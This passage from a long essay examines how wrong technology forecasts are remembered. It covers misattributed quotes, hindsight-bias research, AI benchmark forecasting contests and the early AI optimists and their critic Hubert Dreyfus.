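Krugman's career flourished anyway. He became a New York Times columnist in 2000 and won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2008, as Carmona (2023) notes in *A.I. May Change Everything, but Probably Not Too Quickly*. The prize recognized his work on trade and economic geography, so it doesn't mean that economists had forgiven the fax forecast, which they may never have thought about. He had already won the John Bates Clark Medal, a leading award for economists under 40, in 1991, and one bad forecast about technology could hardly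 threaten a reputation built on trade theory. The mockery gives his opponents a quick way to dismiss whatever he says about technology, but it is unclear whether it persuades anyone who didn't already disagree with him.

### The New York Times and Robert Goddard

In 1920 the physicist Robert Goddard suggested that a rocket could reach the moon. On 13 January the New York Times answered with an editorial, "A Severe Strain on Credulity". Its writer thought that a rocket needed air to push against, and remarked that Goddard "only seems to lack the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools". The blogger Althouse (2019) reprints much of the editorial in *50 years ago today, The New York Times withdrew its 1920 article*.

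The newspaper had the physics wrong. A rocket moves forward because it throws gas out backward, which works just as well in empty space. Goddard had shown this by experiment in 1915, according to Astronomy's *Jan. 13, 1920* (2026).

The editorial was less absolute than its reputation suggests. Near the end, in a passage reprinted by We Love Garrett Reisman (2008), the writer conceded that a rocket that left the atmosphere fast enough "may reach the moon". But he refused to believe, until somebody did it, that the rocket could carry enough explosive to make a flash visible from Earth.

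On 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 left for the moon, The New York Times printed a correction. It said that rockets can function in a vacuum and that "The Times regrets the error". Althouse points out that the correction did not apologize to Goddard, who had died long before, and Astronautics Now complains that it made the physics sound as if it had been discovered after 1920.

Goddard was right, but he seems to have suffered more than the newspaper did. The science writer Benningfield says Goddard avoided publicity after the editorial. In 1924 he explained the physics in Popular Science, but few people understood him, and the American government took little interest in his rockets before the Second World War. The editorial can't account for all of that. The Smithsonian Institution had given him a grant in 1916, and Benningfield says he moved to New Mexico because his neighbors complained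 about a launch. The editorial writer had little to lose personally, since the piece appeared as the newspaper's opinion.

### Quotations that nobody can trace

These three dismissals are real, but many equally famous ones are not. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015) reports that no speech or document supports this. The earliest known mention, a 1986 post on the Usenet discussion network, may derive from a newspaper article that dated the remark to 1958, two years after Watson's death.

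The line may have come from a remark by his son, Thomas Watson Jr. According to an IBM source quoted by Freakonomics, the younger Watson told stockholders in 1953 that the company had shown plans for one machine, the IBM 701, to about 20 potential customers. IBM expected five orders and received 18. If this is the origin, the joke about the elder Watson expecting hardly any demand began as a report that demand had far exceeded IBM's expectations.

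Charles Duell, the US commissioner of patents, supposedly declared in 1899 that "everything that can be invented has been invented". Popik, in *Everything that can be invented has been invented*, traces the words to a joke about a publisher's office in a comic almanac for that year. By 1920 people were telling a story about a patent official who resigned in 1833 because there was nothing left to invent, and by 1939 the date had moved to 1883. Another version is about Henry Ellsworth, the first commissioner (Conversable Economist, *Exonerating Henry Ellsworth and Charles Duell*, 2015). O'Toole (2023), in *Anecdote Origin*, says researchers have found no significant evidence that either man made the claim.

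An article on IPMall shows that the story spread because compilers copied one another without looking for Duell's report to President McKinley. *The Experts Speak*, a collection of bad predictions, attributed the line to the report, but its source note cited only another collection, from 1981.

Repetition also distorts real quotations. The Hustle's introduction to Stoll's article credits him with a sentence about computer hardware and software reaching their limits in the mid-1990s, but that sentence doesn't appear in the article printed below the introduction. Bott (2005), in *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes*, reports that Kevin Maney, who wrote a book about Watson, checked about half a dozen famous technology quotations and found only one genuine. Duell became a symbol of foolish pessimism for a forecast he didn't make, so lasting mockery is a poor measure of how wrong somebody was.

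### Promises that people mock

People also laugh at forecasts that were too hopeful. Sweeney (2017), in *I think there is a world market for maybe five computers*, mentions the self-satisfied chuckle with which we look back on nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners. A list at Bilkent University includes Eddie Rickenbacker's 1924 forecast that cars would have folding wings within a few decades. Another familiar target is the promise that nuclear power would make electricity "too cheap to meter", though homes still have electricity meters. People also mock the hope that the Segway, a self-balancing electric scooter, would transform city travel, since it never came close to replacing the car.

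In both of those cases, the joke is usually about the technology. Many people who know the phrase "too cheap to meter" couldn't say who used it, whereas the joke about the fax line is about Krugman himself. If that pattern is common, wrong forecasts hurt optimists' reputations less than skeptics'. But a handful of examples can't establish that, and people still associate Rickenbacker with his forecast of flying cars.

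Others made the opposite mistake to Krugman's during the internet boom. In 1998, according to BloombergQuint, the economist Rudi Dornbusch argued that the boom would last forever. Scott McNealy, then head of Sun Microsystems, was so sure that the internet had changed the economy that he alone among his executives opposed austerity. Neither mistake seems to have been mocked as widely as Krugman's, but Krugman has written a newspaper column for decades, so many more people have had a reason to look for his mistakes.

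In the Red Herring column, Krugman was mocking an optimist, Herman Kahn, whose 1967 book *The Year 2000* forecast a 30-hour working week with 13 weeks of vacation. Kahn also listed 100 innovations as very likely by 2000. Krugman counted about a third that had happened, including home computers and pocket phones. The rest, including undersea cities and robots that clean houses, had not.

### What the collections leave out

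A dismissal becomes famous only if the technology succeeds. When the technology fails, the skeptic was right and nobody has any reason to repeat what he said. Kahn's list is useful here because he drew it up before anyone knew which innovations would arrive. Suppose that in 1967 a different skeptic had rejected each of the 100 innovations, and a different enthusiast had endorsed each one. Taking "about a third" as 33, the results would be:

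| | 33 innovations that arrived | 67 that did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Skeptics** | Wrong, and worth quoting | Right, and forgotten |
| **Enthusiasts** | Right | Wrong, and worth quoting |

A book of foolish dismissals would include the 33 skeptics who were wrong. Readers might conclude that skeptics are always wrong, although skeptics as a group were wrong only a third of the time. A book of foolish promises would include 67 enthusiasts and make readers too distrustful of enthusiasts instead. Hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem more predictable once people know it, would make everyone in both books look more foolish than they were.

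The skeptics' better score doesn't mean they were more useful. Krugman couldn't think of an important technology since 1967 that was missing from Kahn's list, so the skeptics would have rejected all the important ones. Krugman also did the count himself, in a column arguing that technology had disappointed people.

Collections are just as misleading about how people treat skeptics. Suppose 3 of the 33 mistaken skeptics become lasting jokes and the other 30 carry on unnoticed. The book will include only the three, so mockery will look certain even though the risk was about 9%. Compilers also prefer famous names, because a blunder by the head of IBM is funnier than the same blunder by a clerk. These books therefore tend to miss people whose careers were ended by a wrong forecast, as does Luu's list of well-known futurists.

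### The quotations in arguments about AI

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's remarks about computer chess are the standard example of a foolish dismissal of AI, but people arguing about AI also cite dismissals of other technologies. When Krugman wrote in 2023 that AI's economic effects would take longer to arrive than many expected, several readers quoted his earlier line comparing the internet's economic impact to the fax machine's. *A famous economist once remarked* (Althouse, 2025) reports that the Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle used the same line in an August 2025 article on whether AI was a bubble. McArdle paired it with the economist Robert Solow's 1987 observation that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and she thought that gains from AI would probably follow.

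Krugman's mistake is a fair answer to anyone who says AI must be overrated because eminent economists think so, but it is not evidence that AI's effects will be large or quick. Solow's remark supports McArdle more, because productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, and an absence of measurable gains in 2025 could be temporary too. But computers are only one technology, and Krugman (2026) draws a less cheerful lesson from them in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*. He calls AI "certainly not a passing fad" but stresses how soon the productivity boom from computers faded.

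Stoll's article is a more specific warning to AI skeptics, because its worst forecasts relied on faults that engineers soon fixed. Someone who argues that AI will never be useful because current systems make mistakes takes the same risk. But engineers don't fix everything, and Kahn's undersea cities were never built. To learn how often faults like these persist, researchers would need a list of AI forecasts compiled in advance, including the failures.

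## How failed AI forecasts are remembered and forgotten

Some researchers have compiled lists of AI forecasts that include the failures, and others have collected forecasts in advance and scored them later. The two kinds of record give different impressions. The failures on the lists are mostly predictions of progress that didn't come true, but forecasters who predicted AI's test scores in the early 2020s usually guessed too low. People's memories may widen the difference, and so may the lack of dates on many forecasts of stagnation.

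### Forecasts about Nixon

In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974; published in a journal in 1975) used Richard Nixon's 1972 trips to Beijing and Moscow to test how well people remember their own forecasts.

Students at two Israeli universities estimated the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes of a trip by President Nixon, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing to a joint space program. Between two weeks and several months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their estimates and to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then said which outcomes they thought had occurred. About 120 of them completed every stage.

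Among students whose errors leaned one way or the other, about three-quarters remembered giving events that had happened a higher probability than they had actually given. For events that had not happened, 57% remembered giving a lower probability than they had, which could easily be chance. The first error was more common after a longer delay, affecting 67% of students after two weeks and 84% after several months.

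Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical remembered probability for each original one:

Event happened: remembered = 54 + 0.37 × original

Event did not happen: remembered = 7 + 0.63 × original

| Original forecast | Remembered, if the event happened | Remembered, if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61.4% | 19.6% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 38.5% |
| 80% | 83.6% | 57.4% |

After an event had happened, students who had thought it unlikely typically remembered having thought it more likely than not. The lines overstate this bias in the most surprising cases, because random memory errors also pull extreme numbers toward the middle. Some of the points behind the lines are also based on five or fewer answers.

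The students' original forecasts were fairly well calibrated, but students believed that 10% of the events they had given a 0% chance had happened. Such surprises almost disappeared in the forecasts they remembered making.

Other students, who had made no forecasts, said afterward what they would have predicted. The researchers compared these answers with forecasts that others had made beforehand and found much the same bias. A commentator who made no forecast about an AI system might just as sincerely believe that he would have predicted it.

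### How large the bias is

Two reviews of later experiments found a modest effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found that knowing the outcome shifted judgments by an average of 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42).

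If people's estimates follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.39 means that a typical person who knows the outcome rates it as more predictable than about 65% of people who don't know it. With groups of equal size, the figure converts to a correlation as follows:

0.39 ÷ √(0.39² + 4) ≈ 0.19

The two reviews therefore nearly agree.

Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events, so their average effect may be too high for news about AI. They also found that experiments designed to reduce the bias did not produce smaller effects. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, are more hopeful and say that thinking of other explanations for what happened helps.

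### Three kinds of hindsight

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three beliefs: "I said it would happen," a false memory of a forecast; "It had to happen," a belief that events could not have gone otherwise; and "I knew it would happen," a belief in one's own foresight. The research they review covers medical diagnoses, labor disputes, business startups and many other subjects, but they don't mention AI forecasts, so applying the three beliefs to AI is an inference.

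False memory probably makes a wrong forecaster's error seem smaller. A commentator who gave AI a 10% chance of passing a test may, after it passes, recall giving it even odds. The commentator's admirers may also remember "it can't" as "it can't yet", though this is more speculative, because Fischhoff and Beyth tested only people's memories of their own forecasts.

Misremembering old forecasts could help skeptics more than optimists. Skeptics are usually wrong about something that happened, such as an AI system winning a gold medal, while optimists are usually wrong about something that didn't, such as AGI arriving by 2025. In Fischhoff and Beyth's study of predictions about Nixon's trips, students' memories of their own predictions changed more reliably when an event happened than when it didn't. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that people pay less attention to reports of what didn't happen.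 They also noted that the trips achieved less than observers had expected, so students may have remembered being surprised by what didn't happen. Other topics might not show the same gap.

Skeptics and optimists should both look worse for their wrong forecasts when people believe the outcome had to happen. According to Roese and Vohs, the better the story people can tell about an outcome, the more strongly they believe this. Even a surprising outcome can come to seem inevitable once people find an explanation for it. After AI succeeds at mathematics, the skeptic seems obtuse because people can say that more computing power was bound to produce the result. When AGI fails to arrive on time, people can say that a chatbot was never going to become a general intelligence within a year, which makes the optimist seem foolish. Either explanation may be correct, but it was much harder to be sure of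 it beforehand.

People who believe they saw an outcome coming are likely to judge those who missed it even more harshly. Roese and Vohs describe a physician sued for missing a tumor on an X-ray that looked normal. A second physician, who has seen a later X-ray with an obvious tumor, testifies that the first should have spotted it. Someone who has used a capable AI system for a year may judge an old forecast that AI would stagnate the same way. They may also give little credit to the optimist who was right, because the result now seems like something everybody knew.

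False memory protects forecasters less when their forecasts are in writing. If a columnist wrote that AI would never pass the test, readers can look up the sentence, even if the columnist remembers it as milder. Those readers may still think the result was obvious all along. Hindsight should therefore harm reputations most when people published definite forecasts and least when they made vague remarks in conversation.

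Professional forecasters may also conceal their surprise. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence says that intelligence analysts rarely appear, or let themselves appear, very surprised by events. But people sometimes judge their own forecasts too harshly. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster recalls deciding that AI had clearly disproved her January prediction that it couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. When she looked again, it was less clear than she had assumed.

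### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

By 2018 there were around 1,300 public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, according to a count by the research project AI Impacts cited in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined an older, smaller and better-known collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some indication of when AI would match human abilities.

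Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range. The years varied widely, and experts' predictions were similar to those of journalists and amateurs. About a third of each group expected AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction: 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala mention a common explanation, that a date about 20 years away is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too distant for the prediction to be proved wrong during the researcher's career.

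They also tested the joke that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save their lives. It didn't hold up, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Fifteen of the 95 predictions in the MIRI dataset had failed by 2012. The median predicted date was 2030, so we can't yet tell whether the predictions as a whole were too early or too late. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the project removed duplicates, survey results and predictions that the same person had repeated within ten years, among other changes. This left 65 predictions with the same median.

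The collection probably also makes people look more optimistic than they were. AI Impacts found that people surveyed gave dates about ten years later than similar people did in public statements. Its *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* explains that people tend to announce beliefs they think others don't hold. Someone who expects human-level AI to take several centuries may see no reason to mention it.

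AI Impacts (2015) suspected that experts were also too optimistic by decades, because people who expect AI soon are more likely to enter the field. If so, experts should have overestimated progress when researchers began asking them about specific tests, but they mostly underestimated it.

### The MATH benchmark

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, launched a contest to forecast AI's scores on four benchmarks, or standard tests. Professional forecasters competed for $5,000 on each. The hardest for AI at the time was MATH, a set of math competition problems on which the best system scored 6.9%.

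Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports the results for the first deadline, 30 June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (understanding video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images that mislead AI) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

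The score on MATH rose by 43.4 points, about seven and a half times the 5.8 points that the forecasters had expected. They had thought the score would not pass 50% until 2025, and even that forecast had surprised Steinhardt, who thought it too fast. He recalls that when his group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond AI.

Luck made the error look bigger, because the 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline. An earlier cutoff would have left the forecasters much closer to the truth. The contest website also kept some of them from expressing as much uncertainty as they wanted. But Steinhardt had paid another group, Samotsvety, for a forecast without this restriction, and it gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026, four years after the deadline.

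Eli Lifland called his own published forecast for MATH "quite poor" in the discussion that followed. Another reader argued that forecasters should have put the chance of even an 80% score above 5%, since results on a different benchmark had once jumped from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The argument may be good, but the reader admitted to making it after the fact, when it is much easier to think of.

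Some forecasters improved quickly. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt scored forecasts he had registered in July 2022. A year later, the MATH result, 69.6%, was slightly below the middle of his range, and the MMLU result was somewhat above the middle. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. But the forecasters in his original contest expected far too little progress on MMLU for the second year in a row.

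### Experts and superforecasters

A larger study found errors in the same direction. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others experts in subjects such as AI and climate change. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
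|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, another benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. But there were only four results, and they weren't independent, because fast progress in language models affected all of them. Across all 38 questions with known answers, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

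The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. The Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen. Alexander's rock succeeds for a similar reason. But predicting no change would have been badly wrong about AI's scores in mathematics.

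More recent evidence also suggests that forecasters underestimate AI progress. In mid-January 2026, the forecaster at Planned Obsolescence predicted the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete 50% of the time by the end of the year. By early March, her forecast already seemed clearly too low. AI has improved at forecasting too. Steinhardt noted in 2022 that AI systems were much worse at it than people. In 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Earlier that year, the Institute had asked superforecasters when AI would beat them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected to the Institute's summary of their answers, arguing that "bullish" was the wrong word for their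 views.

Forecasts of test scores can also be too high. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of forecasts graded as they fall due, includes a prediction that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of questions, by the end of 2025. The best score listed is 37.2%. No AI has yet met a demanding definition of AGI, so everyone who promised such a system by 2025 was too early. Some forecasters have underestimated AI on several tests, while others expected it to match people at everything too soon.

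### Why undated forecasts disappear

These scored underestimates are seldom associated with a famous person. The 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave the Olympiad gold medal summarizes many people's answers, and hardly anyone outside the field could name one of those forecasters. When Musk promises AGI by a certain year, however, the forecast comes from one well-known person.

When a forecast has a date, journalists and compilers know when to check it. One edition of Keenable's list of missed deadlines gives a single failed prediction for each of 23 people, and all but one of them expected something too soon. A prediction stays on the list even if the event happens later. State of AI Report's *Predictions* grades its own forecasts just as strictly. In 2023 it predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. It marked that forecast wrong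 a year later, although the predicted spending did happen afterward.

Collections of AI forecasts rarely include a prediction that AI is about to stall if it has no date. Armstrong and Sotala placed claims that AI is impossible in a separate category, along with general comments about the field, and left them for later papers. AI Impacts did include dated doubts. It would record "AI will not be here by 2080" as a forecast that human-level AI is unlikely before that year. Skeptics can therefore make forecasts that are as easy to check as an optimist's.

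Some graders are openly more lenient toward skeptics. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) counts a failed forecast of AGI by 2025 as wrong, but excuses "cautious underestimates", in which someone wrongly said something would not happen, unless that person was clearly wrong about the direction. This is one obscure website, so it doesn't show that the public is equally forgiving.

Even people who judge both errors equally harshly may punish a dated one more often. The average cost of making a forecast depends on three things:

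Expected cost = chance of being wrong × chance that people notice × loss if they notice

Suppose that a dated forecast and an undated one each have a 50% chance of being wrong, and that either would cost its author 10 points of reputation if people noticed the error. They notice 80% of failed dated forecasts but only 10% of failed undated ones:

Dated: 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 points

Undated: 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5 points

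The numbers are invented, but they show how an undated forecast could do one-eighth as much reputational damage as a dated one, even if nobody favors its author. Repeating an undated forecast also adds little damage. Someone who says every year for a decade that AGI will arrive next year leaves ten failed forecasts, while someone who says every year that progress is about to hit a wall may leave none that a person compiling failed forecasts can use. The second forecaster can also treat the next disappointing product as proof of having been right all along.

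Optimists can leave out dates too. Armstrong and Sotala's database can't show which side does so more often, because its 162 predictions without timelines also include scenarios, plans and warnings from people who expected AI to succeed.

### Old promises and new forecasts

People remember some early optimists, above all the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, and hold their failures against those who predict AGI today. Armstrong and Sotala made a careful version of this argument. They found that the 15 failed predictions, most of them from before AI's loss of favor in the 1980s and 1990s, had about the same time horizons as the rest. They concluded that newer predictions might well suffer from the same biases.

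The record of failed forecasts is a good reason to doubt a confident date for AI, but only weak evidence that the date is wrong. If people in every decade say that AI is 20 years away, most of them will be mistaken, but eventually some will be right, and their forecasts would look just like the failed ones until just before AI arrived.

The early optimists may not have been typical of their time. All six predictions from before 1980 in AI Impacts' version of the database put human-level AI less than 30 years away, which is the median for the whole collection. If each prediction had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance that all six would is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that answers to a larger early survey were not unusually optimistic. Critics who cite the field's early promises against a researcher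 who predicts AGI today may be relying on a few people who spoke in public and overlooking many who were more cautious.

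## Early AI researchers who overpredicted, and their critic Hubert Dreyfus

Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Marvin Minsky made the best-known of AI's early promises, and all three won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus ridiculed such promises in 1965, while he was teaching at MIT, and angered the AI researchers there. He seems to have suffered more for his criticism than the optimists did for their wrong forecasts, though their reputations suffered somewhat too. Dreyfus was right to doubt their promises but wrong about some other important things.

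### What they predicted

On 14 November 1957, Simon gave a talk he had prepared with Newell at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. They published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics valued. They also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

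Simon went further in 1960, writing that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". He republished the passage in 1965. In 1967 Minsky said he was convinced that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, gives both statements in context. The table also includes a forecast that Life magazine attributed to Minsky in 1970.

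| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997, 30 years late |
| A computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Failed; true by 2026 at the latest, up to 59 years late |
| A computer writes music that critics value | 1967 | No agreed test |
| Most theories in psychology are programs or statements about them | 1967 | Failed, and still untrue |
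| Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Failed, and still untrue 46 years later |
| AI "substantially solved" | About 1997, if a generation is 30 years | Failed; people still dispute it in 2026 |
| A machine has average human intelligence (attributed to Minsky) | 1973–1978 | Failed; Minsky denied making the forecast |

The chess prediction is the easiest to score. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov over six games in 1997 (Conversable Economist, *1957*, 2020), but the match was not for the world title (*Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, post, 2020).

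The theorem is harder to date because people disagree about which theorems count as important. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) examined one early claim of success. A reviewer had praised a program for finding a geometry proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the proof was of an elementary theorem about isosceles triangles and went back to Pappus, around 300 AD.

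Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate Simon's 1960 forecast by quoting it alone, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, some problem solving and services that need face-to-face contact. But this doesn't weaken the forecast much, since Simon could expect people to keep their jobs and still believe that machines would be able to do them. Suppose a machine does ten times as much clerical work as a person and twice as much gardening. If machines are scarce, it makes sense to leave the gardening to people, even though the machine is better at both.

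The Life quotation is much less reliable. The journalist Brad Darrach reported that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

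These errors make Minsky's denial believable but don't prove it. Minsky later said he had agreed at the time with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent machine might take from four to 400 years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981. The range is far more cautious than what Minsky wrote in 1967, and he may have misremembered his old views, as Fischhoff and Beyth's students did.

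Some in the field were less hopeful. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27% expected AI at the level of an adult human within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. Some of them may have become more cautious after the failures of the 1960s, as the mathematician I. J. Good did. In 1962 he guessed that machines would transform science in 1978, but by 1970 he had moved the date for such a machine to about 1994.

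### Prizes after the deadline

Minsky won the Turing Award in 1969. Simon and Newell shared it in 1975, and Simon won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that four of the first ten Turing Award winners were AI specialists. The fourth was McCarthy. These men founded the three leading AI laboratories and helped build the computer science programs at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

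The 1975 award is the best evidence that a failed forecast did little harm, because it came eight years after the deadline for the four predictions and honored two of the people who had made them. Minsky received his award only two years after forecasting success in AI within a generation, too early for anyone to say he was wrong. Simon's Nobel recognized his work on how people and organizations make decisions, so, as with Krugman's prize, the judges may never have considered his forecasts about computers.

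Simon did face some criticism. The computer chess researcher Hans Berliner, quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, remembered him mainly as the man who made the chess prediction, and said he had laughed at it because he knew too much about chess. But Berliner misremembered the occasion, dating the talk to 1956 and describing it as Simon's inaugural address as the society's president.

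Simon did not regret his predictions. When the philosopher William Rapaport emailed to ask where he had published the one about chess, Simon replied that he considered all four "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again in the same position (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). That assessment was generous, since the chess prediction took four times as long to come true as he had forecast.

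### Who paid for the cuts of the 1970s

Even if the optimists kept their honors, their mistakes may have hurt other researchers. The usual evidence is the Lighthill report. According to McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked James Lighthill to review AI to help it decide which work to support. Lighthill was a distinguished expert on fluids with no background in AI. In *Lighthill Report* (1972), he described the result as a layman's view after two months with the literature.

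Lighthill approved of AI as a tool for factory automation, psychology and neurology, but was far more dismissive of research into AI for its own sake, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). The Science Research Council published his review in 1973 with replies from other scientists (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, *Lighthill Report*, 1973). According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the review led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities.

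Earlier promises probably made the results look worse. Dreyfus had remarked in 1965 that AI was failing only by its own researchers' expectations. In 1982 Patrick Winston of MIT recalled that AI researchers had once exaggerated more and more because money was hard to get, and he feared another disappointment. If Winston was right, researchers made their predictions partly because funds were short, and those predictions then helped cause later shortages.

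But the British cuts had other causes. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. He also shows that the council steered Lighthill's supposedly independent review from the start. Given its own doubts and Lighthill's beliefs, the council might have cut AI funding even if nobody had promised a computer chess champion.

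In the United States, several different things happened, and Muehlhauser collects them from histories of the field:

- In 1966 an advisory committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none soon would. The government then canceled its funding for machine translation, on which, by Dreyfus's account, five agencies had spent about $16 million in ten years.
- In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of what simple neural networks could not do, and money for research on those networks almost disappeared.
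- The Mansfield Amendment required DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to favor work with a military purpose over basic research.

The funding cuts to machine translation come closest to a punishment for overprediction, since its enthusiasts had promised high-quality results and failed to deliver them. But these enthusiasts were not the people who forecast human-level AI. Neural network researchers lost funding after criticism from Minsky, who was an optimist about AI in general. The Mansfield Amendment would have affected basic research even if all of Simon's predictions had come true.

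Haigh doubts that AI as a whole declined in the 1970s. He reports that membership of SIGART, the AI group of the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Membership doesn't measure funding, and researchers in a growing field can still lose their grants. But according to a summary of an interview with him by the podcast network TWiT, the 1970s funding "frost" hit the elite laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, while most working researchers were not in crisis. The optimists had founded those laboratories, so if Haigh is right, the American optimists bore a good share of the cuts themselves, though they kept their prizes and posts. British researchers outside the two favored universities could more fairly say that they lost funding because of other people's promises.

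In Communications of the ACM, Haigh dates the real AI winter to the 1980s, when a boom in expert systems (programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow problems) collapsed. The winter lasted two decades. Muehlhauser thinks the boom was mostly about commercial products, not human-level AI, so it would be unfair to blame the slump on Simon's 1957 talk. By 1984 Minsky was among the skeptics, arguing that expert systems relied largely on 20-year-old techniques.

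### What Dreyfus said about chess

Dreyfus came to AI through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organization in California. RAND hired Dreyfus as a consultant to evaluate its AI program, which Newell and Simon led, according to Brey (2001). Paul Armer, who had commissioned the work, expected an impartial critic. After reading Dreyfus's attack, Armer delayed publication but decided that disliking its conclusion was no reason to suppress it, according to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*. The paper sold widely once it was published.

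Dreyfus described a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He thought this happened because digital computers, unlike people, can't notice what matters without checking everything, tell essential features from incidental ones, or tolerate ambiguity. A chess player, for example, sees at once that a rook is undefended, before working through the possible moves. A program has to work through possibilities from the start, and their number soon becomes unmanageable.

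Dreyfus concluded that computers would succeed at rote tasks and simple formal ones such as checkers, have only limited success at chess, and fail at everyday language. He wrote that significant progress on the harder tasks would need "computers of an entirely different sort". He also wrote that the limit was near, which makes the paper an undated forecast of stagnation.

Two years before Simon's deadline, Dreyfus wrote that no program could yet play "even amateur chess". That was doubtful, because a few pages earlier he had quoted a description of a 1957 program's games as "passable amateur games". People sometimes misremember him as having said that no computer would ever play chess. But he did argue that attempts to improve chess programs would run into limits of principle, and his readers could reasonably take that as a forecast.

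In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. SIGART's newsletter printed the game under Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess. He protested that the remark had been a statement of fact, not a prediction.

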